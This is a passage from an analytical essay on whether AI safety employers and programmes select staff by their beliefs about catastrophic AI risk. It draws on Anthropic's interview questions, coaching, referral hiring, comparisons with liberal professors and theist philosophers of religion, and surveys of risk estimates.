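The company's public statements don't mention the stock question, and Fore printed no reply to his request for comment. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" and asks candidates for non-technical roles to have a genuine interest in it. It also writes that AI could bring unprecedented risks and benefits. Its advert for a recruiter, *Recruiter, Technical*, lists "a realistic assessment of its risks and limitations" among the desired qualities. Bea, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, and Callum, who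 puts it at 60%, would both call their assessments realistic.

### What the stock question measures

In the scenario, Anthropic has already stopped for safety reasons, so a candidate can approve of the decision without expecting it ever to happen. Ruth, who puts the risk at 0.5%, could honestly say she would want the company to stop if it found its next model too dangerous.

A promise to accept the loss would even cost Ruth less than Callum. Suppose each would own $2 million of stock. If Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that the company will ever have to stop and Callum thinks the chance is 40%, she expects to lose $20,000 and he expects to lose $800,000. The question is therefore a poor measure of a person's risk estimate, and people who doubt the risk may find it easier to answer well.

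It comes closer to measuring willingness to sacrifice, though the sacrifice is hypothetical and would be easier for a candidate with large savings. The wording also matters. People can support a decision that makes them miserable, so a candidate asked how they would *feel* may give a worse-sounding answer than one asked what they would *do*.

The question may also measure loyalty, since the candidate has to trust the company leaders' reasons for their decision. Someone who cares about the outcome might object that stopping would achieve nothing because rivals would carry on, perhaps less carefully. Anthropic's own hope of starting a "race to the top" on safety depends on its continuing to compete.

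| Applicant | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | would accept the loss | thinks it will almost certainly never happen |
| Callum | would accept the loss | is sure the danger is real |
| Bea | would accept it only if stopping lowered the risk | compares the consequences |
| Viktor, who only wants the job | would accept the loss | has learned the expected answer |

An interviewer who wants a quick yes would prefer the other three candidates to Bea, while one who asks for reasons might prefer Bea. Interviewers can adapt the questions, so they may be selecting for different properties.

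Candidates also have to describe a moral dilemma they faced and how they handled it. The answer is probably more informative, because an interviewer can ask for details about a real event.

Some managers at Anthropic emphasise other qualities. Burleigh (2026), in *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for*, reports that Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding product, likes generalists, people with low egos and "empiricists" who drop an idea when the evidence is against it. This empiricism resembles openness to arguments about AI risk, but his example was a product idea that a customer rejects, and someone could give up such an idea without ever reconsidering their views on extinction.

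### Coaching

Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, according to Bloomberg reporting that Fore cites. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview preparation company, told Bloomberg that the expense made sense when a new job could raise someone's salary by $200,000. At those prices, coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of such an offer by two percentage points.

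Much of this money probably goes on technical practice, but coaches also prepare people for the culture interview. One coach on IGotAnOffer offers a guide to Anthropic's seven values with 14 practice questions, likely follow-ups and examples of what a strong answer should show. Exponent's *Anthropic culture guide* says a strong answer to "Why Anthropic?" shows genuine interest in the company's safety-focused mission. Pelaez, in *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, calls the interview arguably harder than the technical rounds, although a company that sells coaching has a reason to make interviews sound difficult.

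A test becomes less useful when people who lack the quality it measures learn to pass it. Suppose half the candidates interviewed would really put the mission above money. Without preparation, 80% of the committed candidates and 30% of the others pass, so 73% of those who pass are committed. If preparation raises those pass rates to 90% and 75%, the committed share of those who pass falls to 55%, close to the 50% among all candidates.

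The IGotAnOffer coach works on candidates' real stories, which could help a sincere person who explains herself badly. If coaching helped only people like her, it would make interviews more accurate. But an insincere candidate can learn what to say as easily as a sincere one, and has more to gain from practising.

Employers could look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a better-paid job that a candidate turned down. Anthropic already matches donations of up to a quarter of an employee's equity grant. Requiring a binding promise to donate that much would put off people who want the job for the money, but also people with debts or families to support. Employers still wouldn't learn how high a candidate thinks the risk is, since a donor might give everything to malaria charities.

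Technical tests can lose their value too. *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the manager stopped because Claude, the company's AI model, is better at them. Anthropic's careers page still describes live coding for technical roles. A manager who drops a coding test can watch someone work for a few weeks instead, but it is much harder to observe whether someone would give up a fortune, because the occasion may never arise.

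### Referrals and work trials

Smaller organisations also no longer trust what applicants write. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. It follows a round of eight interviews in 2026 about jobs in operations and management, mostly with senior staff at governance and field-building organisations. (One of the eight was a written reply, and one was a second conversation with the same person.) The people interviewed in that round said that language models have made applying so easy that a large number of applications no longer indicates interest, and good prose no longer indicates clear thinking.

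Most of the employers hired through personal connections. They disagreed about whether mission alignment or professional skill matters more. Some put alignment first because a new employee can learn about the field later, while a lack of commitment is harder to fix. Others put skill first, reasoning that anyone who applies for an insecure job at the field's usual pay has already shown some commitment. Nobody has tested which approach leads to better hires. Employers agreed more about work tests, which let them judge an operations candidate's skill without settling what alignment means.

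The sample was tiny, and the two interviewers were trying to move into such jobs themselves, which they acknowledged could bias them towards seeing barriers. But MATS Research found something similar in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, most of them about technical work. The most important hiring signal was a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Senior researchers have little time to supervise anyone, so their organisations try hard to avoid bad hires. Academic references counted for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

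MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since a fellowship is a good place to earn such a recommendation. Its interviewees suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, none of which is a belief about catastrophe. Some also wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as longer projects do.

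The MATS report mentions mission alignment only once, as something that can help an outsider get a safety research job at a large AI company. When these companies need engineers to build safety methods into products, they mostly recruit from their existing staff. An engineer who joined to work on search or advertising could therefore move into AI safety without going through a reading group, a fellowship or an interview about the mission.

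Hiring through referrals can filter people by belief even if nobody discusses risk. Suppose 100 equally skilled people want a job, half of whom put the risk at 20% and half at 2%. If 40% of the worried half know someone in the field who will vouch for them, but only 10% of the doubters do, the employer will choose from 20 worried people and five doubters. The average estimate in this group is 16.4%, compared with 11% among everyone who wanted the job.

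### Context, trust, identity and belief

Experienced professionals are often rejected early for jobs they have the skills to do. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, gergo (2025) blames this on a lack of "context", meaning familiarity with a field's ideas, organisations and ways of working. gergo thinks that most people can acquire context fairly quickly, but that senior jobs demand more of it. For example, a venture capitalist who wants to become a grantmaker probably needs to know more than the main concepts and a list of organisations.

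Employers can easily mistake a lack of context for a lack of commitment. A newcomer who is deeply worried about AI may not know the terms insiders use to express that worry, while someone like Viktor can learn them without being worried. Employers can also mistake trust or membership of effective altruism for commitment.

| Property | What an employer can observe | Someone who might have only this one |
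|---|---|---|
| Context | familiar terms, knowledge of the field's organisations | a philosopher who has studied the case for catastrophe and rejects it |
| Trust | a recommendation from a respected colleague | a programmer whose old manager now works in AI safety |
| Identification with effective altruism | group membership, a giving pledge | a malaria donor who thinks AI risk is overrated |
| Belief that the risk is high | only what the candidate says | a nurse who expects AI to end humanity but has never heard of the field |

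These properties often go together because people acquire them in the same places. A student who spends two years in an AI safety group will probably pick up the vocabulary, make friends who can recommend her and come to share some of the group's beliefs. An employer who sees that she has the vocabulary and the recommendations may assume she shares the beliefs too. The employer will usually be right, but will also turn away people like the nurse, who may share the employer's purpose more fully than the student does.

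People disagree about how long it takes to gain context. Several people in the eight interviews thought that a competent senior professional needs only weeks, and one described a hire with no AI safety experience who soon made the organisation much more efficient. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring. For research managers, some interviewees thought a background close to research was essential, while others thought seniority mattered more.

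### Whether hires should be effective altruists

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether their organisations should hire outsiders. Membership of the movement used to be a convenient sign that a candidate had both context and commitment, but it has become harder to interpret as AI safety has grown beyond effective altruism. Employers haven't agreed on a replacement.

Those who favour hiring members of the movement point out that outsiders need time to learn its concepts and working habits, and that the first few hires can set an organisation's culture. They also worry that staff with more conventional values will gradually pull the organisation towards the mainstream. Some argue that shared values matter most when results are hard to measure. A trading firm can measure how much money each employee makes for it and pay accordingly, but an organisation trying to improve the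 long-term future can't measure its employees' results this way, so it has to trust them to pursue the right goals.

Their opponents reply that an organisation's mission isn't the same as effective altruism. A researcher may care about safe AI and still think the movement's method of ranking causes is pointless. Membership also tends to go with a certain social network, style of thinking and class background, which few employers would deliberately select for.

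Low pay may make the outsiders who apply less able on average, even if outsiders in general are as capable as effective altruists. A talented effective altruist might accept a salary below the market rate for the cause, but an outsider who accepts it may have no better offer. This problem should be smaller where pay is competitive, as some participants in the debate believe it already is for junior jobs.

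Some organisations have hired outsiders successfully. Effective altruism's Serbian group hired two people part-time, for marketing and outreach, who had experience of charities but not of effective altruism, and had them take the movement's introductory course in their first month. An effective altruism conference in Utrecht hired a professional event manager who had never heard of effective altruism, and a colleague called her "amazing". None of these jobs required judging how dangerous AI is. The accounts also come from people who support hiring outsiders, and failures are less likely to be written up.

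### Jobs in which beliefs about risk affect the work

An accountant can prepare correct accounts whatever she believes about extinction risk. Such beliefs seem much more relevant to a grantmaker's work, but even there, a person's overall risk estimate matters less often than one might expect.

Suppose a grantmaker can fund one of two AI safety projects. The first would remove a ten-thousandth of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the second would remove half as much. The first is twice as good whether she puts the risk at 20% or 2%, because her estimate scales the value of both projects equally.

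Her estimate of AI risk matters when she compares AI with another cause. Suppose a biosecurity project with the same price as the better AI project would remove a thousandth of the risk of an engineered pandemic. If she puts the pandemic risk at 1% and considers the two catastrophes equally bad, the AI project is better only if she puts the AI risk above 10%. At 20% it is twice as good as the biosecurity project, and at 2% it is a fifth as good.

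Within AI safety, beliefs about *how* things might go wrong have more influence than estimates of the total risk. Someone like Nora Belrose, who was more worried about permanent inequality than about an AI takeover, would fund different projects and choose a different research agenda from someone with the opposite view, even if their total estimates were the same. To learn how a candidate would make such choices, an employer should ask which dangers she would work on and why, since it would learn little about this from a single risk estimate.

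| Job | Beliefs that could change the work |
|---|---|
| Grantmaker for several causes | how likely an AI catastrophe is compared with other disasters |
| Grantmaker or research lead within AI safety | which dangers are most likely, and which projects would reduce them |
| Policy adviser | how urgent the danger is, and how much cost it justifies |
| Recruiter | what counts as a sensible view in other people |
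| Accountant | hardly any |

A recruiter may make no judgements about AI in her work, but she can influence who makes them later. This may be why Anthropic asked for a recruiter with a realistic view of the risks, although the phrase could also be standard wording.

People also change jobs within an organisation. Someone hired to run the office may later want to choose research projects, and turning her down because of her beliefs will probably cause resentment. Some employers therefore want everyone to be aligned from the start. An easier solution is to hire mainly for competence and consider alignment again before letting someone make important decisions, by which time colleagues will have seen how that person works. This fits Van den Steen's prediction that shared beliefs matter most among employees with the most influence.

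### People with low estimates who got in

Belrose worked in AI safety even though she put the chance of an AI takeover at 1%. Her case doesn't show how employers treat people with low estimates, because an employer may not have known hers or may have cared only about her research.

Rohin Shah, who is much more senior, leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In an interview recorded in December 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he stressed that his opinions were his own. According to a summary by the podcast's host, Wiblin, Shah expects researchers to see problems coming and thinks they can already make progress on overseeing systems more capable than people. He also said where he thinks "doomers" go wrong, though he still sees some risk at the point when AI systems become powerful enough to take over. His relative optimism hasn't kept him from leading a team that aims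 to reduce existential risk. But he made his name within the AI safety community, so he already knew the field well and people in it trusted him. A stranger with the same opinions might have found it harder to get in.

When Shah's team advertised several jobs, Google DeepMind wrote that there was "no one 'type'" it was looking for and that it wanted "excellent people". Many jobs at Anthropic also don't seem to require believing that the risk from AI is high. Fore counted more than 500 openings there in August 2026, about 90 of them in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Some of the people who fill these jobs probably think catastrophe is very unlikely, but they still have to pass the culture interview.

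No published case seems to exist of an applicant telling an AI safety employer that the risk was below 1% and then being hired, or being rejected for that reason. Rejected applicants often can't tell whether their views were the reason. Anthropic lets them reapply after 12 months but gives no feedback on interviews, so a candidate who admitted to doubts won't know whether to hide them next time.

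## The political skew of professors as a comparison

American professors are far more liberal than the public. Critics and defenders of universities disagree about whether departments keep conservatives out or conservatives choose other careers. The same question applies to AI safety and people who doubt catastrophic risk, but there is much more research on professors.

The gap is widest in certain subjects. In 2011 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked the conservatives in an audience of more than 1,000 social and personality psychologists to raise their hands, and three did. Professors as a whole are less uniform. The sociologist Neil Gross surveyed more than 1,400 of them in 2006, according to UBC News' *Study examines politics of professors* (2010). According to Inside Higher Ed, his 2007 analysis found that professors may be more moderate than many people believe.

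### Rival explanations

Some conservatives blame the skew on discrimination, saying that departments reject conservative applicants or treat them badly. Another possibility is that students become more liberal during their training. Others point to differences in values or ability. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggested that liberals might be cleverer, more curious about new ideas or readier to accept low pay.

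Gross prefers a different explanation. AAUP's *Small Fish, Big Pond*, a review of his book on the subject, summarises it as the view that universities are liberal because liberals choose to work there and most conservatives don't. He compares professors to nurses. Econlib (2010) quotes a press report in which Gross says that men make up less than 6% of nurses mainly because most people think of nursing as a woman's career, though discrimination may also contribute. Similarly, because professors have a reputation as secular liberals in tweed jackets, a conservative student who would enjoy research and be good at it may never consider becoming one.

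Gross calls this "political typing", according to The Society Pages, a sociology site. The explanation doesn't depend on liberals being cleverer or more curious. In a passage quoted in the National Association of Scholars' *Typecasting*, Gross and his co-author Ethan Fosse wrote that their findings contradict the idea that "liberals are smarter than conservatives".

But discrimination could have created this reputation or could sustain it. A conservative who hears that departments won't hire her may stay away whether or not the rumour is true. The National Association of Scholars, which criticises liberal dominance of universities, was suspicious of the theory. The full title of its *Why Professors Are Liberal* raises the possibility that the theory is an "apologia" rather than an explanation.

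### Decomposing the gap

Gross and Fosse (2012), in *Why are professors liberal?*, first tested older explanations on data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Pooling the answers from 1974 to 2008 gave them only 325 professors. According to Harvard's *why academics are so liberal*, they measured politics by where people placed themselves on a seven-point scale and used a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, which divides the gap between two groups into a part that measured characteristics account for and a part that they don't.

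For example, suppose 90% of professors and 10% of other Americans have an advanced degree. On a scale where 7 is the most liberal, other Americans average 4.5 if they have an advanced degree and 3.9 if they don't, for an overall average of 3.96. Professors average 5, so the gap is 1.04 points. If 90% of other Americans had advanced degrees, and the averages for those with and without degrees stayed the same, their overall average would rise to 4.44. Degrees would therefore account for 0.48 points, or 46% of the gap, and leave 0.56 points unexplained.

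Gross and Fosse found that professors are more liberal than other people partly because more of them have advanced degrees and incomes that are low for their education. Professors are also more often Jewish, non-religious or members of less conservative Protestant churches, and more tolerant of controversial ideas. According to Inside Higher Ed, several of these characteristics explained a significant part of the political gap.

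This explanation is statistical and leaves the causes open. Studying for a doctorate may make people more liberal, or liberals may be more likely to study for one. The unexplained part of the gap includes everything the researchers couldn't measure, such as discrimination, so its size doesn't show how much typing matters. Gross and Fosse proposed typing as a theory that fits their results, but they couldn't test it directly with their data.

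A similar decomposition would be useful in AI safety. If the field's staff give higher risk estimates than the public, some of the difference may come from their age, education or knowledge of AI. Such an analysis would require asking staff and outsiders the same questions, and nobody seems to have published one.

### Tests for discrimination

Gross, Fosse and Joseph Ma tested for political discrimination at an early stage of an academic career by emailing the directors of doctoral programmes, posing as prospective students. Some emails mentioned work on a Democratic campaign, some mentioned work on a Republican one, and others didn't mention politics. The replies showed no "statistically or substantively significant evidence of bias", according to UBC News' *Professors and politics* (2017). The researchers therefore also considered the difference too small to be important, which matters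 because a large difference can fail to reach statistical significance in a small experiment.

This kind of experiment can detect bias. Black Youth Project reports that when prospective graduate students contacted more than 6,000 faculty members for guidance, white men were the most likely to get attention.

But a director who would prefer not to admit Republicans may still answer their emails politely. Wood's *A Flawed Experiment* called the study an ingenious idea that "foundered" on the details, and Paul Peterson, a professor of government at Harvard, also criticised the method. Gross told The Harvard Crimson that the research showed "no direct discrimination against conservatives in the graduate student application process". The experiment does not support a claim that strong, because nobody in it applied to a graduate programme.

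Universities' replies to enquiries can even show the opposite bias from their admissions decisions. In *Understanding Discrimination in College Admissions*, fictitious applicants asked American universities to waive their application fees. White applicants were much more likely to get a waiver than Black or Asian applicants, although earlier research on acceptance decisions had found bias in favour of Black applicants.

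The second survey in *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology* (Inbar and Lammers, 2012) asked about decisions with higher stakes. In it, 292 psychologists rated how far a conservative perspective would count against a paper or grant application, how reluctant they would be to invite a conservative colleague to a symposium, and whether they would favour the more liberal of two equally qualified job candidates. The table shows the share who chose "somewhat", the midpoint of the seven-point scale, or higher.

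| Decision | Would do so themselves | Thought colleagues would |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Reviewing a grant application | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| Reviewing a paper | 18.6% | 34.2% |
| Inviting someone to a symposium | 14.0% | 29.6% |

More liberal respondents were more willing to discriminate, especially in hiring (a correlation of 0.44). Conservatives reported a more hostile climate than liberals did, averaging 4.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.9, but the sample included only about 18 conservatives.

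These answers are about hypothetical choices, and only about 15% of invited psychologists took part. Respondents also weren't asked how they would treat a paper with a liberal slant, so they may have objected to any political slant. Inbar and Lammers replied that this wouldn't explain why liberals were so much harsher on conservative work. They thought the survey was more likely to understate discrimination, because people don't like to admit to it. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of views in universities, describes a later extension of the survey to other disciplines and still lists self-selection among the plausible explanations for the gap.

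The results on hiring and on enquiries are compatible. Every student who enquires can get a reply, but hiring one candidate means rejecting the rest, so a small preference can decide who gets a job without affecting who gets a reply.

Even so, discrimination would have to be severe to produce the whole skew. Inbar and Lammers's second survey had almost 14 liberals for every conservative. If equal numbers of each applied and departments screened them only once, conservatives would have to be about a fourteenth as likely as liberals to pass. If there were four rounds of screening and conservatives were half as likely to pass each one, the ratio would be 16 to 1. If they were 80% as likely to pass each round, it would be only 2.4 to 1. Mild discrimination could therefore add to the effect of self-selection, but couldn't produce the whole skew without it.

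In AI safety, someone who doubts the risk might have 80% of a believer's chance at each of three steps: getting into a course, a fellowship and then a job. She would be about half as likely as the believer to get through all three, although no single step would look very biased.

### Philosophers who study God

Most professors' political views have little to do with their work. Philosophy of religion is a closer comparison with AI safety, because one of its central questions is whether God exists, and people who already believe in God have a special reason to study it.

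In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% accepted or leaned towards theism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, 69.5% accepted or leaned towards theism, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a theist, but earlier surveys found a similar gap. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares the 2009 PhilPapers survey with two of De Cruz's own, one of them with Johan De Smedt.

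| Survey | Specialists surveyed | Theists among specialists | Theists among other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 47 | 72.3% | 11.6% |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 2016 | 271 | 73.1% | 23.9% |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 119 | 60.5% | 15% |

The 2009 survey covered 931 philosophers, so these percentages imply that about a quarter of the theists specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with less than 2% of everyone else. Either theists are much more likely to choose the subject, or people become theists by studying it.

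To find out which, De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion how they entered the field and whether their beliefs had changed. About 61% were theists, nearly all of them Christian, and 18% were atheists. Religious upbringing or identity had helped lead 44% of the respondents into the subject, while a third mentioned philosophical interest. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, and 13 had gone the other way. Without these changes, there would have been slightly more believers, so conversion doesn't explain why most of them are theists.

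The philosophers described their own pasts, and anyone who had lost their faith and left the subject was not included. Many of the philosophers who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they could have specialised. But the 13 who became religious are too few to account for a group with 85 theists.

Believers did engage with the arguments. Only 18% of all respondents reported little or no change in their views, and many said their beliefs had become more sophisticated or less dogmatic, a change that wouldn't show up in a count of theists. However, 14% put their religion before their philosophy. One said that if philosophy contradicted a plain reading of the Bible, he would "redo [his] sums". Callum, the applicant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% and never weighs an objection, would presumably treat a reassuring argument about AI the same way.

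Other philosophers, most of whom are atheists, aren't a neutral comparison group either. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that students often see philosophy as hostile to religion, so believers are less likely to continue with it. This is Gross's typing theory applied to religion. If the argument is right, philosophy as a whole attracts atheists while philosophy of religion attracts theists, and neither majority shows what an unselected group would believe after studying the arguments.

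### How well the comparison fits AI safety

A chemist's vote has no bearing on her chemistry, so a chemistry department gains nothing by preferring Democrats. An AI safety employer that prefers people who think there is a risk worth reducing is choosing people who agree with the purpose of the job. That justifies this preference, but not a further preference for people with higher estimates of the risk, since someone who puts it at 2% and works on it because the stakes are so large also agrees with the purpose. If an employer rejected her for an equally skilled and committed candidate who puts the risk at 30%, and the job didn't depend on the difference, that would be much more like political discrimination.

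In some academic fields, political views bear on the work itself. Social psychologists study prejudice and ideology, so their politics can affect which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers, much as a research lead's beliefs about risk can in AI safety.

The two cases also differ in whether a belief can be shown to be wrong. Inbar and Lammers accept that geologists don't have to welcome colleagues who think the Earth is flat, but argue that political and moral beliefs often can't be true or false in this way. An AI catastrophe will either happen or not, so an estimate of the risk can be better or worse founded. But the evidence is far less conclusive than the evidence that the Earth is round. An AI safety programme that treats doubters like flat-earthers therefore assumes an answer to a question that its own researchers still study.

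Typing seems likely to affect who enters AI safety too. Students who associate the field with science fiction or effective altruism may rule it out before reading anything, as Hanna's flatmate did when she saw the poster for a reading group. But many students have never heard of AI safety, so its reputation can't put them off, whereas almost everyone has some picture of a professor. The field's reputation may also have been changing quickly since the Hugging Face incident.

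Persuasion probably matters more in AI safety than in universities. Introductory AI safety courses set out to explain why advanced AI could be catastrophic, whereas a chemistry degree isn't meant to change anyone's politics. But De Cruz's results suggest that study doesn't always move people towards a field's majority view, since slightly more of the philosophers in her sample lost their religious faith than gained it.

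Religious belief also tends to begin much earlier than concern about AI. Many of De Cruz's philosophers grew up in religious families, so their beliefs clearly came before their studies. Hardly anyone now entering AI safety grew up in a family that worried about AI. An applicant may have become concerned only last year, through the same books and forums her course will assign. This makes self-selection harder to tell apart from persuasion.

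Doubters also have better career prospects in philosophy than in AI safety. An atheist can build a career at a university by attacking arguments for God's existence. Someone who attacks the case for catastrophic risk from AI may find fewer jobs in AI safety, because funders mostly want to reduce the risk rather than debate whether it exists. The share of doubters in AI safety could therefore be lower than the share of atheists in philosophy of religion, even if both fields were equally willing to listen to doubters.

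In Inbar and Lammers's surveys, psychologists thought their colleagues were more liberal on economics and foreign policy than those colleagues said they were. In the first survey, 18% called themselves conservative on economic issues, far more than Haidt's three raised hands would suggest. Inbar and Lammers think conservatives hide their views because they fear the consequences. An AI safety organisation could easily make a similar comparison by asking its staff anonymously for their own risk estimates and for a guess at their colleagues' average. If the guesses were much higher than the actual average, doubters would probably be keeping quiet.

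### An enquiry experiment for AI safety programmes

Researchers could adapt the email experiment to test whether AI safety programmes treat doubters differently. Nobody seems to have done this. They would invent a student with a good computer science record and write in her name to people who run reading groups, courses and fellowships, asking whether she would be a good fit. Each recipient would get one of four versions of the email, chosen at random.

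The versions would differ in two sentences. In one, the student would mention an essay she wrote for a student newspaper, arguing that the risk of an AI catastrophe is either about 30% or about 1%. Mentioning an essay is more natural than telling a stranger a probability, and it resembles the campaign work in the original experiment. In the other, she would say either that she wants to spend her career reducing the risk or that she mainly finds the research problems interesting.

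Varying both sentences separates a preference for students who give high risk estimates from a preference for students who are willing to act. The table gives invented rates at which recipients might encourage the student to apply.

| Version of the email | If programmes favour high estimates | If programmes favour willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, wants a career in it | 80% | 80% |
| 30%, likes the problems | 80% | 50% |
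| 1%, wants a career in it | 50% | 80% |
| 1%, likes the problems | 50% | 50% |

The researchers would measure the effect of the risk estimate by comparing the average of the first two rows with the average of the last two. The difference is 30 percentage points in the first column and zero in the second. If programmes favoured only openness, neither sentence should make much difference. The researchers could test for openness directly by adding a request for the best criticism of the case for catastrophic risk and recording whether recipients recommend anything serious.

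The main practical problem is that the field is small. If recipients encourage 80% of worried students but only 60% of doubters, the experiment would need about 160 recipients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they encourage 70% of doubters, it would need about 580. Kairos supports a little over 100 student-group organisers a semester, and some of them run the same group. An experiment could therefore detect strong bias against doubters but would probably miss the kind of mild bias that builds up over several steps.

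Sending several versions to each programme would increase the sample, but organisers know each other and might notice the pattern. They might also search for the student online and find nothing. Many programmes take applications only through a form, so their staff may ignore all enquiries or send everyone the same link. Employers are already wary of applications written by language models, and a polished email from a stranger could look as if a model wrote it.

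The experiment would also deceive people who haven't agreed to take part. If each reply took ten minutes, 160 recipients would lose about 27 hours in total, some of which they would otherwise have spent on real students. Once organisers learned about the experiment, they might become more suspicious of newcomers with unusual views, the people it was meant to help. The researchers could limit the harm by getting approval from an ethics board, ending each exchange after one reply, telling recipients afterwards and never identifying a programme.

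Even a well-run experiment would measure only how people respond to an enquiry. As with the professors, a friendly reply wouldn't show that a programme would admit the student. A low reply rate for doubters would also be hard to interpret, because an organiser with little time might reasonably answer the students who seem most likely to come, and doubters may seem less likely to.

A programme could learn more by testing its own admissions. Its reviewers would agree in advance to score some fictitious applications among next year's real ones, without knowing which were which. The researchers would vary the same two sentences, record the scores and withdraw the fictitious applications before anyone made offers, so no real applicant would lose a place. However, reviewers who knew about the test might take more care than usual to be fair.

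A programme that uses a language model to score applications, as MATS did in its summer 2026 round according to the unsigned analysis, could test the scoring for bias without deceiving anyone. It could take 1,000 old applications, make two copies of each that differed only in the applicant's risk estimate, and compare the scores. This would take almost no staff time and would detect even a small bias in the model's scoring, but not bias in the mentors' choices.

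None of these tests covers people who never get in touch, and if Gross is right about professors, most of the filtering happens before anyone does. To study it, researchers could vary how programmes advertise, as the Zambian government did when it recruited health workers. They could advertise the same reading group with posters about preventing catastrophe at randomly chosen universities and posters about unsolved technical problems at the rest. Everyone who signed up would give an anonymous risk estimate before the first meeting. If the technical posters attracted more people with low estimates, that would be direct evidence that the field's image keeps some doubters away.

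## Whether insiders' estimates reflect knowledge or selection

People who work in AI safety give higher risk estimates than other AI researchers, who in turn give higher estimates than people with strong forecasting records. Insiders may worry more because they know more about the danger, or because recruitment and hiring mostly select people who are already worried. All three groups have been surveyed, but each answered a different question.

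### Field leaders

The newest figures for insiders come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to make their answers public gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people said 70% or more.

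A strict filter on risk estimates should leave hardly any low values, while a filter on openness should leave many. The leaders' answers don't fit either pattern neatly. Their estimates vary enormously, but none of the 59 leaders answered below 5%. If they were a random sample of the field's leaders, we could be 95% confident that no more than about one leader in twenty would answer below 5%.

This floor is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question wasn't limited to AI. Someone who thought AI harmless might still say 5% because of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The median American's estimate for extinction from any cause within about a century is also 5%. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Nora Belrose, who put an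 AI takeover at 1% and permanent extreme inequality at 5%, could honestly have given an answer above the floor if she counted such inequality as disempowerment.

### AI researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of five leading conferences or in one journal, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. It collected the responses in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026.

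The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes this wording from the 2023 round. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The forecasters' figures are older and come from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and specialists discuss threats to humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median estimates for extinction caused by AI. The specialists included published AI researchers and people who studied existential risk at think tanks, though one participant complained that they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

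| Group | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 10% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | the same | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | the same | 0.38% |

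These medians are only roughly comparable, because estimates are higher when a question covers a broader outcome and lower when it sets a deadline. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT was released.

Even so, selection alone could produce a median as high as the summit's. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If only the researchers at 10% or above entered AI safety, about half of them (26 out of 51) would be at 25% or above, so their median would be about 25%, the same as at the summit.

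Persuasion could produce the same median. If the arguments tripled every researcher's odds, the median would rise from 10% to 25%, but anyone who started below about 1.7% would still be under 5%. If only a tenth of researchers started that low, a random sample of 59 would have about a 1 in 500 chance of including none of them. The lack of low answers at the summit therefore suggests some selection, unless the broader question explains it.

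However, the selection doesn't seem to favour the highest estimates. The audience at the Harvard lecture, who only had to attend, gave a median of around 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, about twice the leaders' median. Perhaps fatalists rarely make a career in AI safety, or perhaps studying the risk leads some people to lower very high estimates.

### How people got into the samples

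The summit's organisers may have invited people partly because of their views. One critic objected that the organisers chose guests who shared a cluster of ideas, gave them memos by some of its most prominent advocates, polled them, and presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that a meeting on existential risk selects for people who care about it, but doubted that the memos influenced the answers much, because many guests had probably responded before reading them.

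If the critic is right, the summit's median could be too high or too low. Another critic listed several groups that may not have been well represented. Including more academic machine-learning researchers would probably have lowered the median, while including more campaigners for a pause in AI development, or more people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would probably have raised it. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented. Opinion among people working on AI safety may therefore vary more in both directions than it did at the summit.

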